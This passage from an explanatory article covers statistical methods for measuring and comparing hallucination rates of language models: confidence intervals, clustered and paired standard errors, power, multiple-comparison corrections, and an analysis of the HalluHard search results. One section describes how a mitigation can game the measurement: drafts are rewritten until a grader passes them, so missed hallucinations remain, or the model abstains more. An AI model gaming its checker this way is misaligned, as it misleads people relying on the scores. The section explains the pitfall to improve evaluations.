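where $\hat r$ is the observed rate. Here $\hat r$ is zero, so the standard error is zero too, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, 20 clean answers would prove that the model never hallucinates. If it hallucinates once, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, and a negative rate is impossible. With 20 prompts, the lower limit is below zero for one, two or three hallucinations.

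### Intervals for yes-or-no labels

The *Wilson interval*, which the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids both problems. The usual method calculates one standard error from the observed rate. Wilson's method takes each possible true rate in turn, calculates the standard error that this rate would produce, and keeps the rate if the observed result is within 1.96 of those standard errors. If the true rate were 16%, the standard error with 20 prompts would be 8.2 points, and a result of zero would be just inside the limit. At 17% it would be just outside. Solving for the two limits gives

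$$\frac{\hat r+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96. The middle of this interval is the rate we would get after adding about two hallucinated and two sound answers to the data, which is why the interval never shrinks to nothing.

A Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same result. It starts by treating every true rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates these probabilities with the labels. After *h* hallucinations in *n* answers, the updated probabilities, or *posterior*, follow a standard curve, the Beta distribution:

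$$r \sim \text{Beta}(1+h,\; 1+n-h)$$

The 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. Statisticians call it a *credible interval*. Given the starting assumption, the true rate has a 95% probability of being inside it. Many people wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

The next table compares these methods for 20 prompts with one answer each. It includes the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees coverage of at least 95%.

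| Hallucinations in 20 answers | Usual interval | Wilson | Beta posterior | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0.1% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 1 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 1.2% to 23.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 6 | 9.9% to 50.1% | 14.5% to 51.9% | 14.6% to 52.2% | 11.9% to 54.3% |

When no answer contains a hallucination, an upper limit on the true rate can also be calculated by hand. If that rate is *r*, the probability of *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is an approximate upper limit at 95% confidence. For 20 prompts, the limit is 15%. Wilson's limit is slightly higher because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

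DeepSeek V3.2 had no hallucinations on the 91 solvable requests in the study of code traps, but by the rule of three, its rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 3%. To show that a model hallucinates on fewer than 1% of prompts, a tester needs about 300 prompts without a hallucination.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations, where they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 accuracy rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in all. They then counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. Accuracy and hallucination rates behave the same way here, since both are averages of yes-or-no labels.

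With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The other coverage figures in this table are exact calculations for the same setup:

| Questions | Coverage of the usual 95% interval | Studies in which the interval has zero width |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 77% | 18% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 6% |
| 100 | 92.5% | 2% |

Much of the shortfall comes from studies in which the model gets everything right or everything wrong. This happens with real benchmarks too. Bowyer and colleagues found intervals that had zero width or extended above 100% on a tool-use test with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15.

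The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage at every size. Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide, so they contained the true rate more often than they needed to. The *bootstrap*, which draws many new samples from the observed results with replacement and uses the spread of their averages, did about as badly as the usual interval. If the observed results contain no hallucinations, none of the new samples can contain one, so the interval has zero width.

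Because the simulated rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, these figures average over easy and hard cases. The usual interval does better than its average for a model that hallucinates 30% of the time, and much worse for one that seldom hallucinates. Suppose the true rate is 2% and the tester uses 40 prompts, once each. There is a 45% chance of seeing no hallucinations, and the usual interval contains the true rate only 55% of the time, compared with 95% for Wilson's.

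Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model's yes-or-no results, and Bayesian intervals for scores such as F1 that aren't simple averages. They agree that the usual interval is fine for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but see no reason to use it even then, since the alternatives are just as easy to calculate and no worse. They deliberately don't specify how many questions are enough to make the usual interval safe.

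One objection to the Bayesian version is that it starts by assuming all hallucination rates are equally likely. Few people would consider a rate of 90% as likely as one of 2% for a current model. A more realistic assumption would give a narrower interval, but testers could disagree about which one to use, and a developer might choose one that favors its own model. Bowyer and colleagues also kept the equal-likelihood assumption when they simulated models that were mostly very good or mostly very bad, and the Bayesian intervals generally still had coverage at least as good as the usual intervals.

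### Scores averaged over several answers

The Wilson and Beta formulas need one yes-or-no label per prompt. In the invented study, each prompt has five labels, so a prompt's score can be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Putting all 200 of Model A's answers into Wilson's formula would give an interval of 24% to 37%, which is much too narrow because the five answers to each prompt are not independent.

A better choice is a *t interval* on the 40 prompt averages. It replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier because the standard error is itself an estimate. The multiplier is 2.02 for 40 prompts, 2.36 for eight and 4.30 for three. For Model A, the interval is 30% ± 11 percentage points.

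The uncertainty is far greater for a single category of eight prompts. If Model A's rate in the category is also 30%, and the category's prompts vary as much as the whole set, the standard error is 12.3 points and the interval runs from 1% to 59%. To measure every category as precisely as the overall score, the team would need 40 prompts in each, or 200 in total.

A t interval can also run below zero. A *logit-t interval* prevents this by converting the average to log-odds, calculating the t interval on that scale and converting the limits back to percentages.

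| Method for Model A | All 40 prompts | One category of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Average ± 1.96 standard errors | 19% to 41% | 6% to 54% |
| t interval | 19% to 41% | 1% to 59% |
| Logit-t interval | 20% to 42% | 10% to 63% |
| Wilson, treating all answers as independent | 24% to 37% | 18% to 45% |

The first three methods nearly agree for 40 prompts, so the choice between them matters much less than averaging the repeats first. With eight prompts they differ widely, and none is very reliable. Neither t method works if a model never hallucinates, because the prompt averages don't vary. The safe fallback is to apply Wilson's formula or the rule of three to the number of prompts. If a model gives five clean answers to each of 20 prompts, the rule of three puts its hallucination rate on similar prompts at up to 15%, even though there are 100 answers.

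The evalstats package has similar defaults. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, the September 2026 paper that introduced it, tested many methods on simulated data and on samples from real benchmark results. For sets of 15 to 100 items, it recommends Wilson intervals for yes-or-no scores and logit-t intervals for continuous scores between 0 and 1, which would include averages over several generations. It strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. The software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would give no interval for a category of eight.

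The package also offers intervals designed for repeated runs, including a version of Wilson's, but the paper leaves testing them to future work. Until someone tests them, averaging the runs for each prompt and using a t or logit-t interval seems more cautious.

These intervals don't account for grading errors. When a model does the grading, the paper recommends never running statistical tests on the model's raw scores, even if they agree closely with people's. In simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because a grader with little random error can still have a consistent bias, and less random error makes that bias look more like a real effect. With yes-or-no labels, closer agreement reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

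The paper's remedy is prediction-powered inference, in which people grade a random sample of at least 15 answers. The grader is worth using if its squared correlation with human scores is at least 0.4, the level at which it adds about as much information as 50% more human labels. Below 0.2, it is too poor to use by the paper's standard. The package applies the correction only to sets of at least 50 items and can't yet combine it with repeated runs. The invented study has fewer than 50 items and uses repeated runs, which is another reason for people to grade all 400 of its answers.

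### When prompts are related

All these intervals assume that the prompts are unrelated, but benchmarks often include several questions about one document. The CitizenQuery benchmark, for example, has nine questions for every government web page. If a model is wrong about the subject of a page, it may get several of the nine wrong, so the nine questions provide less information than nine about different pages.

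Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*, which economists and other social scientists have long used for grouped data. A cluster is a group of related prompts, such as all those about one passage. If *d<sub>ic</sub>* is the score on prompt *i* in cluster *c* minus the overall average, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i<j}d_{ic}\,d_{jc}}$$

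The formula starts from the ordinary standard error, SE, and adds a term for every pair of prompts in the same cluster. The term is positive if both scores are above average or both below, and negative if they are on opposite sides. If scores within a cluster are no more alike than any others, the terms roughly cancel out. If the prompts in a cluster always get the same score, the cluster counts as a single prompt. If the 40 prompts in the invented study were ten families of four, and Model A scored the same on all four prompts in each family, its standard error would be 11 points instead of 5.5.

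Miller calculated the standard error with and without accounting for related questions, using Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, accounting for them roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The test therefore gave only as much information as one with about a ninth as many unrelated questions. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, it barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.51.

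The five answers to each prompt also form a cluster. If the team applies the formula to all 200 of Model A's labels, clustered by prompt, it gets the same 5.5 points as it does from the 40 averages.

The team shouldn't treat its five prompt categories as clusters unless it wants to draw conclusions about other categories. The formula treats the clusters as a random sample of all the clusters that could have been in the test, but the team chose these five on purpose and would use them again.

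The clustered formula also needs many clusters. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small sets of clustered questions, the intervals based on this formula contained the true rate too rarely, as did intervals that ignored the clusters. In the extreme case where all the prompts are about one passage, the deviations from the average add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error close to zero even though the tester doesn't know how the model would do on another passage. With three or four clusters, the problem is smaller but still serious.

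Only a Bayesian method that modeled the clusters had the right coverage at every size. It assumes that each cluster has its own rate, scattered around the overall rate. The software tests many combinations of overall rate and scatter and gives more weight to those that explain the results better.

Another option is to learn from earlier results how alike related prompts are. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tests this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates many versions of school mathematics problems by changing details such as the numbers. As the same number of problems came from fewer sources, the true spread of the scores tripled, but the width of the ordinary interval stayed at about 13.5 points, so its coverage fell from 99% to 54%.

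The proposed correction multiplies the standard error by

$$\sqrt{1+(V-1)\rho}$$

where *V* is the number of versions per source and ρ is the correlation between versions of the same problem, which the tester estimates from a pilot with more sources. With ten versions of each of ten problems, the ordinary standard error was about 3.4 points and the factor was 2.77. The corrected figure of 9.4 was close to the measured spread of 9.2. Across the sets with few sources, the wider intervals had a coverage of 93% to 98%. The correction worked even for 40 tasks from a single source in SWE-bench, a test of software repair, where the clustered formula would be useless. But it depends on the pilot's being similar to the new test.

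### A sample of prompts or the whole interest?

A serious objection to most of this arithmetic is that the choice of prompts adds no error if the listed prompts are the only ones of interest. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) makes this case for published benchmarks. Anyone who repeated the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in difficulty between them are not sampling noise.

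Ye gives the example of a model that always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half. It scores 50% every time, so there is no uncertainty in its score on that benchmark. An interval that accounts for the choice of problems would still be several points wide.

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, also treat the benchmark as the whole population. They aim to save money by asking only some of the questions and estimating the score on the full set. A tester who uses more of the set has less left to estimate. For example, if a service handles 40 fixed requests and the tester tries a random 30 of them, the error from the choice of requests is half what it would be for 30 requests drawn from an unlimited supply.

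Model A's interval is about ±5 points for the 40 prompts themselves, where only run-to-run variation counts, but ±11 points for the wider population of similar prompts. The uncertainty is also greater for the wider population when a model makes no errors. If a model answers 20 prompts five times each without hallucinating, its average hallucination rate on those prompts is probably below 3%, but its rate on similar prompts could be as high as 15%.

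NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* shows the same pattern on a set of difficult science questions. The common method of dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √*n* gives intervals that are valid for the wider population of questions but much too wide for the fixed set.

The fixed-set argument is correct for an automated service with a known list of requests, but it fits most published hallucination scores less well. Most people read a score on 40 questions written by a research team as a guide to how the model will answer their own questions, and a different set of 40 would have served that purpose just as well. Ye accepts that the wider population of problems is the right target when the tested problems stand in for other tasks.

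However, Miller describes the wider population as hypothetical and unseen, and in most studies nobody drew the prompts from it at random. Someone wrote them, or a program generated them and a filter removed the easy ones. The ±11 points for Model A account for chance variation among prompts that the same team might have written in the same way, but not for the possibility that the team's prompts are harder than the ones users type.

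### Twenty-two questions, every day for ten weeks

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an October 2026 report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is a good test of these distinctions because it has few questions and many repeats. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the first report, its staff manually annotated repeated answers from several chatbots to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged the answers on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility (which includes balance), so some of the failures they were looking for are not hallucinations.

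Many answers were reliable, and none of the models repeated the central false claims behind some of the more sensitive questions. But the models sometimes gave outdated information as current, or presented rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases they were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Repeating a question daily is a good way to find occasional wrong answers. If a chatbot gives a particular wrong answer 5% of the time, a single test has a 5% chance of catching it, while 70 daily tests have a 97% chance, provided that the days are independent. The days may not be independent, since a change to the chatbot or to a website it relies on can affect every later answer. Daily testing is also meant to detect such changes. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on 30 of the first 35 days and on only five of the next 35,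 something has almost certainly changed, although the answers alone don't show what.

A single switch from a wrong answer to a right one is weak evidence that a chatbot has changed. A chatbot with a constant 50% chance of getting a question wrong will be wrong on Sunday and right on Monday in about a quarter of weeks. To tell a real change from random variation, a tester needs answers from many days or several answers from the same day.

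The design cannot provide a general error rate. Suppose a chatbot always gets the same two of the 22 questions wrong and the other 20 right. Over 70 days it gives 1,540 answers, of which 9% are wrong. Treating the answers as independent gives an interval of 7.7% to 10.5%. But the answers cover only 22 different questions, and Wilson's formula for two errors in 22 gives 2.5% to 28%, a range that another ten weeks of the same questions would not narrow.

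Even the wider interval would apply only to questions like these, and Full Fact focuses on subjects that matter to public debate rather than a random sample of what people ask. The same is true of its earlier work. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after it published articles about them. A published correction therefore doesn't always fix the answer, but false claims already in circulation are harder than most questions.

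The charity Full Fact says on its project page, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, that it wants to help the public decide which AI tools they can trust. The repeated answers are strong evidence about the 22 questions themselves, which may be enough for rules about voting or asylum. An overall comparison of chatbots would need many more questions. At the same 9% error rate, asking each of 200 questions once, with the questions drawn at random from those that people really ask, would give an interval of about ±4 points and leave roughly an eighth as many answers to annotate.

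## When can one say that a model or a mitigation method hallucinates less?

The 95% interval is 19% to 41% for Model A and, by the same method, about 11% to 29% for Model B. The overlap between these ranges doesn't mean that the 10-point gap is due to chance. The gap has its own standard error, which depends on whether the team compares the models' overall scores or their scores on each prompt.

### Unpaired and paired comparisons

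An *unpaired comparison* uses only the two overall scores. The squares of their errors add up, so

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}$$

Model A's standard error is 5.5 points. For Model B, suppose that τ² is 0.07 and σ² is 0.09, which gives a standard error of 4.7 points. The standard error of the difference is then 7.2 points, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 24 points.

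Dividing the gap by its standard error gives *z*, which is 1.4 here. If the two models had the same true rate, a gap of at least 10 points in either direction would turn up in about 17% of studies. This probability is the *p-value*. Researchers conventionally call a difference *statistically significant* if the p-value is below 5%, which requires a *z* of at least 1.96. By this test, the team hasn't shown that B is better.

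Miller points out that an unpaired comparison works even if the two models answered different random samples of questions. It is often the only choice for someone who has just two published scores and their standard errors. But A and B answered the same 40 prompts, and the unpaired formula does not take this into account.

In a *paired comparison*, the team subtracts B's average on each prompt from A's. If *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference on prompt *i* and *d̄* is the average difference, then

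$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Much of the effect of hard prompts cancels out in these differences. With *r* again for the correlation between the models' per-prompt rates, the expected variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau_A^2+\tau_B^2-2r\,\tau_A\tau_B+\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K}\right)$$

Suppose *r* is 0.7. The choice of prompts then contributes 0.10 + 0.07 − 0.117 = 0.053 to the variance, and run-to-run variation contributes 0.20/5 = 0.04. Dividing their sum by 40 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.8 points, so *z* is 2.1 and the p-value is about 4%. The 10-point gap is significant only in the paired calculation.

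| Generations per prompt | Unpaired standard error | *z* | Paired standard error | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 6.5 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

With one answer per prompt, even the paired comparison would have been inconclusive. Only the prompts on which the models get different labels would help show which is better. Suppose A alone hallucinated on seven prompts and B alone on three, which is again a gap of 10 points. If the two models were equally likely to hallucinate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time, as it would in ten tosses of a fair coin.

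### Is Model B better than Model A?

For these 40 prompts alone, one can say that B hallucinates less. The standard error from run-to-run variation alone is 3.2 points, which gives an interval of about 4 to 16 points in B's favor.

The evidence that B hallucinates less on similar prompts that the team might have written is borderline. The t interval for the paired difference runs from 0.3 to 19.7 points, so the measured reduction of a third could be almost no reduction or a reduction of two thirds. If the correlation had been 0.6 instead of 0.7, the standard error would have been 5.2 points and the difference would not have been significant. B is more likely than not the better model on such prompts, but this evidence is too weak to justify paying much extra for it.

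Even that judgment assumes that the grader treats both models alike and that B isn't simply abstaining more.

Published comparisons gain as much from pairing as the invented one does. Wang worked out the smallest difference between two models that would be significant on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, at an accuracy of about 50%:

| Comparison | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
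| Unpaired, averaging many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaging many answers | 2 to 4 points |

Wang notes that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gave unpaired intervals of about 7 points on either side of each score, so two models had to be about 10 points apart to count as different. Many models in its tables were closer than that.

Pairing and averaging helped just as much when Wang used the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model still in training. The unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. Pairing raised *z* to 1.7, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised it to 3.5.

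Counting wins across benchmarks can also mislead. Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on the 5,000 mathematics problems of MATH, but trails by 3.1 on HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM. Dreadnought therefore wins two of the three tests, and by larger margins, but only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically significant. HumanEval has too few problems to establish a gap of 3 points, and MGSM's 2,500 questions are only 250 problems in ten languages. The results don't show that the models are equally good on these two tests either, because the interval for MGSM runs from −6.1 to +0.7.

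### How many prompts a comparison needs

The *power* of a study is the probability that it will find a significant difference if there is a true difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The smallest true difference that a study can find with this probability is its *minimum detectable difference*:

$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\times\text{SE}$$

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance. The 0.84 adds a safety margin, because if the true difference were exactly at the threshold, a study would measure too small a gap half the time. For the invented study, δ is 2.8 × 4.8, or about 13.5 points. If the true gap was 10 points, the team had only a 55% chance of the significant result it found.

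Solving for the number of prompts gives

$$n=\frac{2.8^2}{\delta^2}\left(\tau_A^2+\tau_B^2-2r\,\tau_A\tau_B+\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K}\right)$$

| Generations per prompt | Prompts to detect 10 points | Prompts to detect 5 points | Answers per model to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 790 | 790 |
| 5 | 73 | 290 | 1,460 |
| 20 | 49 | 200 | 3,950 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many prompts. Repeating each prompt more often reduces the number of prompts needed but increases the total number of answers, so the cheapest plan depends on the cost of a prompt, as with a single score.

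Miller gives an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The example contains an arithmetic error. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 and no run-to-run variation, so pairing reduces the variance from 1/6 to 1/12, not 1/9 as printed, and about 730 questions would be enough. The advice is still sensible because real models vary from run to run and good models can differ by less than 3 points. Distinguishing a 2% hallucination rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 prompts in an unpaired comparison with one answer per prompt.

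A study with low power is also likely to exaggerate any difference it finds. Suppose the true gap between A and B is 5 points. The invented study would get a significant result only 18% of the time. Only measured gaps of more than 9 points would be significant, and these would average about 12 points, more than twice the true gap. The team therefore shouldn't plan its next study around the 10 points it has just measured. About 290 new prompts with five generations each would be enough to detect a 5-point gap.

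If the team keeps adding prompts to the old 40 and retesting until the result is clear, each extra test increases the risk of a false finding. Testing after 40 prompts and again after 80, with the usual threshold each time, raises the risk of finding a difference between two equally good models from 5% to about 8%. With five tests it is about 14%. It is better to fix the number of prompts beforehand, or to test the new prompts separately.

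### Testing several categories

The same problem arises when the team tests each of its five categories. If the two models are equally good in every category, each test has a 5% chance of a false finding, and the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.95^5=23\%$$

A team that compares models A and B on five categories of prompt and announces that B is better at one of them, say false-premise questions, may be reporting a difference due to chance. The problem is far worse on a leaderboard. The 36 models in the first AA-Omniscience ranking form 630 pairs, so if they were all equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about 30 significant differences.

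*Holm's method*, a correction that the Swedish statistician Sture Holm published in 1979, keeps the chance of any false finding at 5% or less. The team sorts its five p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, then 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. Suppose the p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60:

| p-value | Threshold | Result |
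|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | Significant |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | Significant |
| 0.03 | 0.0167 | Not significant; stop here |
| 0.20 | – | Not significant |
| 0.60 | – | Not significant |

Without the correction, the third category would have counted as a finding too.

The correction makes small categories even less informative. With eight prompts, the paired difference in a category has a standard error of about 11 points. A single test would need a gap of about 25 points to reach significance, and the first step of Holm's method would need about 38. The team would do better to choose one main comparison, normally the overall rate, before collecting any data and treat the category results as ideas for a later study. Similarly, a developer who tries four scoring formulas or three graders and publishes the combination with the biggest improvement would do better to choose one combination in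 advance.

### When a mitigation method changes something else

A mitigation method is anything meant to make a model hallucinate less, such as an added instruction, a search tool or further training. To test one, a developer runs the model with and without it on the same prompts, generating new answers in both conditions because regression to the mean can make a useless method look effective. Comparing the results prompt by prompt makes the test much more precise, since a model and a slightly altered version of it usually find the same prompts hard. But a significant drop in the hallucination rate shows only that the method lowered the rate, which can happen without the model becoming more reliable.

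A mitigation method may simply make the model abstain more. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. The table compares these results with those of two methods that each add 30 abstentions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong per question | Wrong per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 33% |
| Abstains on 30 more questions at random | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20% | 33% |
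| Abstains mainly where it would be wrong | 55 | 5 | 40 | 5% | 8% |

Random abstention cuts hallucinations per question by a third, the same reduction as from Model A to Model B, but loses 20 correct answers. Unlike the other method, it doesn't depend on the model having some idea of when it is wrong. Comparing a new method with random abstention at the same rate is therefore a useful check.

Changes in abstention complicate comparisons between commercial models too. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without a search tool, gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and has slightly lower net accuracy. The newer model hallucinates more per question, but this is partly because it answers more of them.

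A method can also shorten the answers. If every answer were half as long, fewer would contain a false claim, even though each claim would be as likely to be false as before.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, shows one way to adjust scores for answer length. In the HealthBench test, health answers earn points for meeting criteria on a list, so longer answers tend to score higher. OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 58.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6. Afterwards, both scored 57.0, so Terra's lead came from writing more. A hallucination test could need the opposite correction, because short answers have fewer opportunities to be wrong.

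A mitigation method may lower the measured hallucination rate by removing only the errors that the grader detects. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain hallucinations, and the grader catches 16 of them without flagging any sound answers. A developer then uses the same grader to check the model's drafts and has the model rewrite any that fail until they pass. The measured rate falls from 16% to zero, but the four hallucinations the grader missed remain, and the rewriting may have added others that it also misses. A different grader, along with people checking a sample of answers produced with and without the method, would find at least some of them.

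Finally, the developer may have tuned the method on the test prompts. Suppose the developer tries ten versions of an instruction telling Model A to be careful, and none has any effect. With 40 prompts and five generations each, the scores still vary by about 2.3 points from run to run, so the best of the ten will probably score around 26% instead of 30%. Generating new answers to the same prompts would show that this improvement was luck. But an instruction may also really help with these 40 prompts and no others, so the final test needs prompts that nobody used for tuning.

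All of this affects what a study should report beside the hallucination rate:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, abstentions and the denominator | A model can lower its rate by answering less |
| Average length, or the number of claims per answer | It can also lower its rate by saying less |
| Number of prompts, generations per prompt and groups of related prompts | These determine the standard error |
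| The paired difference and its interval | Two separate intervals can hide a real difference |
| The grader, and its sensitivity and specificity for each system | A grader can favor one system |
| Where the prompts came from, and which ones the developer used for tuning | Selection can favor one system |
| Model versions, settings and dates | A later run may test a different model |
| Every comparison made, with the main one marked | The best of many results is partly luck |

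Miller also recommends publishing the correlation between the two models' scores. With the correlation and the two standard errors, a reader can calculate the paired standard error without seeing the individual answers.

### HalluHard, with and without web search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests how much web search, probably the most widely used mitigation, helps. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The instructions require the tested model to cite a source for its factual claims, except in the programming conversations.

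A program then extracts the claims that have citations. The grader, GPT-5-mini, searches online for each source, reads the full text where it can, and marks the claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't fully support it. For programming, the grader checks each answer as a whole for invented packages, functions and installation commands.

The models are now about a year old. Fan and colleagues ran two of them both with and without search, and the table gives the hallucination rates for those two. The paper has no confidence intervals, so the last column gives a range for the standard error of each change, calculated from the published rates with the unpaired formula.

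| Model and subject | No search | With search | Change, in points | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | −11.8 | 1.8 to 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, research | 84.0% | 29.6% | −54.4 | 1.5 to 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | −56.4 | 1.5 to 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | +3.3 | 2.6 to 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | +2.1 | 1.7 to 6.7 |
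| GPT-5.2 Thinking, research | 75.3% | 52.6% | −22.7 | 1.7 to 6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | −25.2 | 1.7 to 6.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | −16.4 | 2.4 to 4.2 |

The range is wide because the claims are not independent. To save money, Fan and colleagues scored only 100 of the 250 conversations in each subject other than programming, and graded up to five claims per answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims. They describe this number as enough for a reliable estimate. The low end of the range treats all 1,500 as independent, and the high end treats each conversation as a single observation. (For programming, the figures are 600 answers and 200 conversations.)

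The true figure lies somewhere between the two, and some of the paper's other results suggest that the low end is too optimistic. Between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer, depending on the model, reappeared later in the same conversation. Fan and colleagues also ran the Chinese model GLM-4.7 at three temperatures and concluded that temperature made almost no difference. Yet the model's hallucination rate on legal questions was 64.6% at one setting and 69.4% at another. This gap of 4.8 points would be significant with 1,500 independent claims (*z* = 2.8), but it looks much more like noise if the effective sample is nearer to 100.

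Even with the largest standard errors, five of the eight changes are at least three standard errors from zero and would remain significant after Holm's correction for eight tests. Search clearly reduced the measured hallucination rate for both models on research and medical questions, and for GPT-5.2 on programming questions. The drop for Opus on legal questions is probably real. Neither of the two increases is significant even with the smallest standard errors, so there is no good evidence that search made either model worse.

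On average over the four subjects, search cut the rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Opus and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2. These averages combine the share of claims in three subjects with the share of whole answers in the fourth, so they aren't the chance of any particular thing being false. With search, Opus had the lower average, but GPT-5.2 did better on programming by 13 points, which is about three standard errors even with the largest estimate of that error.

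It is less clear how much search would help someone who doesn't ask for citations. A model without search has to cite from memory, and a true statement counts as a hallucination if the model cites the wrong paper for it. On research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Part of the improvement therefore comes from looking up references, which is useful to a lawyer or a scientist but matters less to someone who only wants a correct answer.

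Search may also have changed which sources the models chose. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often retrieved research papers, many of them PDF files that the models couldn't open from the links. They think this explains why the content of GPT-5.2's claims so often lacked support in the source. With search, this happened for 51.6% of its claims on research questions, against 29.5% for Opus. If they are right, Opus's lead over GPT-5.2 comes partly from citing pages that are easier for the models to read.

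Answer length is another possible confound. Fan and colleagues try to deal with it by grading the same number of claims from each answer, so that long answers do not count for more than short ones. A model can still lower its hallucination rate by making only safe claims, because a random sample of those claims will also be safe.

The grader was accurate enough to detect the large changes but not the small ones. On about 120 claims from ten research answers, it agreed with the consensus of two people 97% of the time about whether the reference was right, and 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time on these questions. An error rate of 12% can't produce a drop of 54 points, but it could easily produce a change of 2 or 3 if the grader is stricter with one kind of source. Fan and colleagues don't report separate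 agreement figures for answers with and without search.

The choice of baseline also matters. GPT-5.2 can reason at different effort levels before it answers. Without search, its hallucination rate on legal questions was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The comparison with search used the medium setting. If the baseline had been high effort, search would have appeared to raise the rate by 10 points instead of 2.

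### OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

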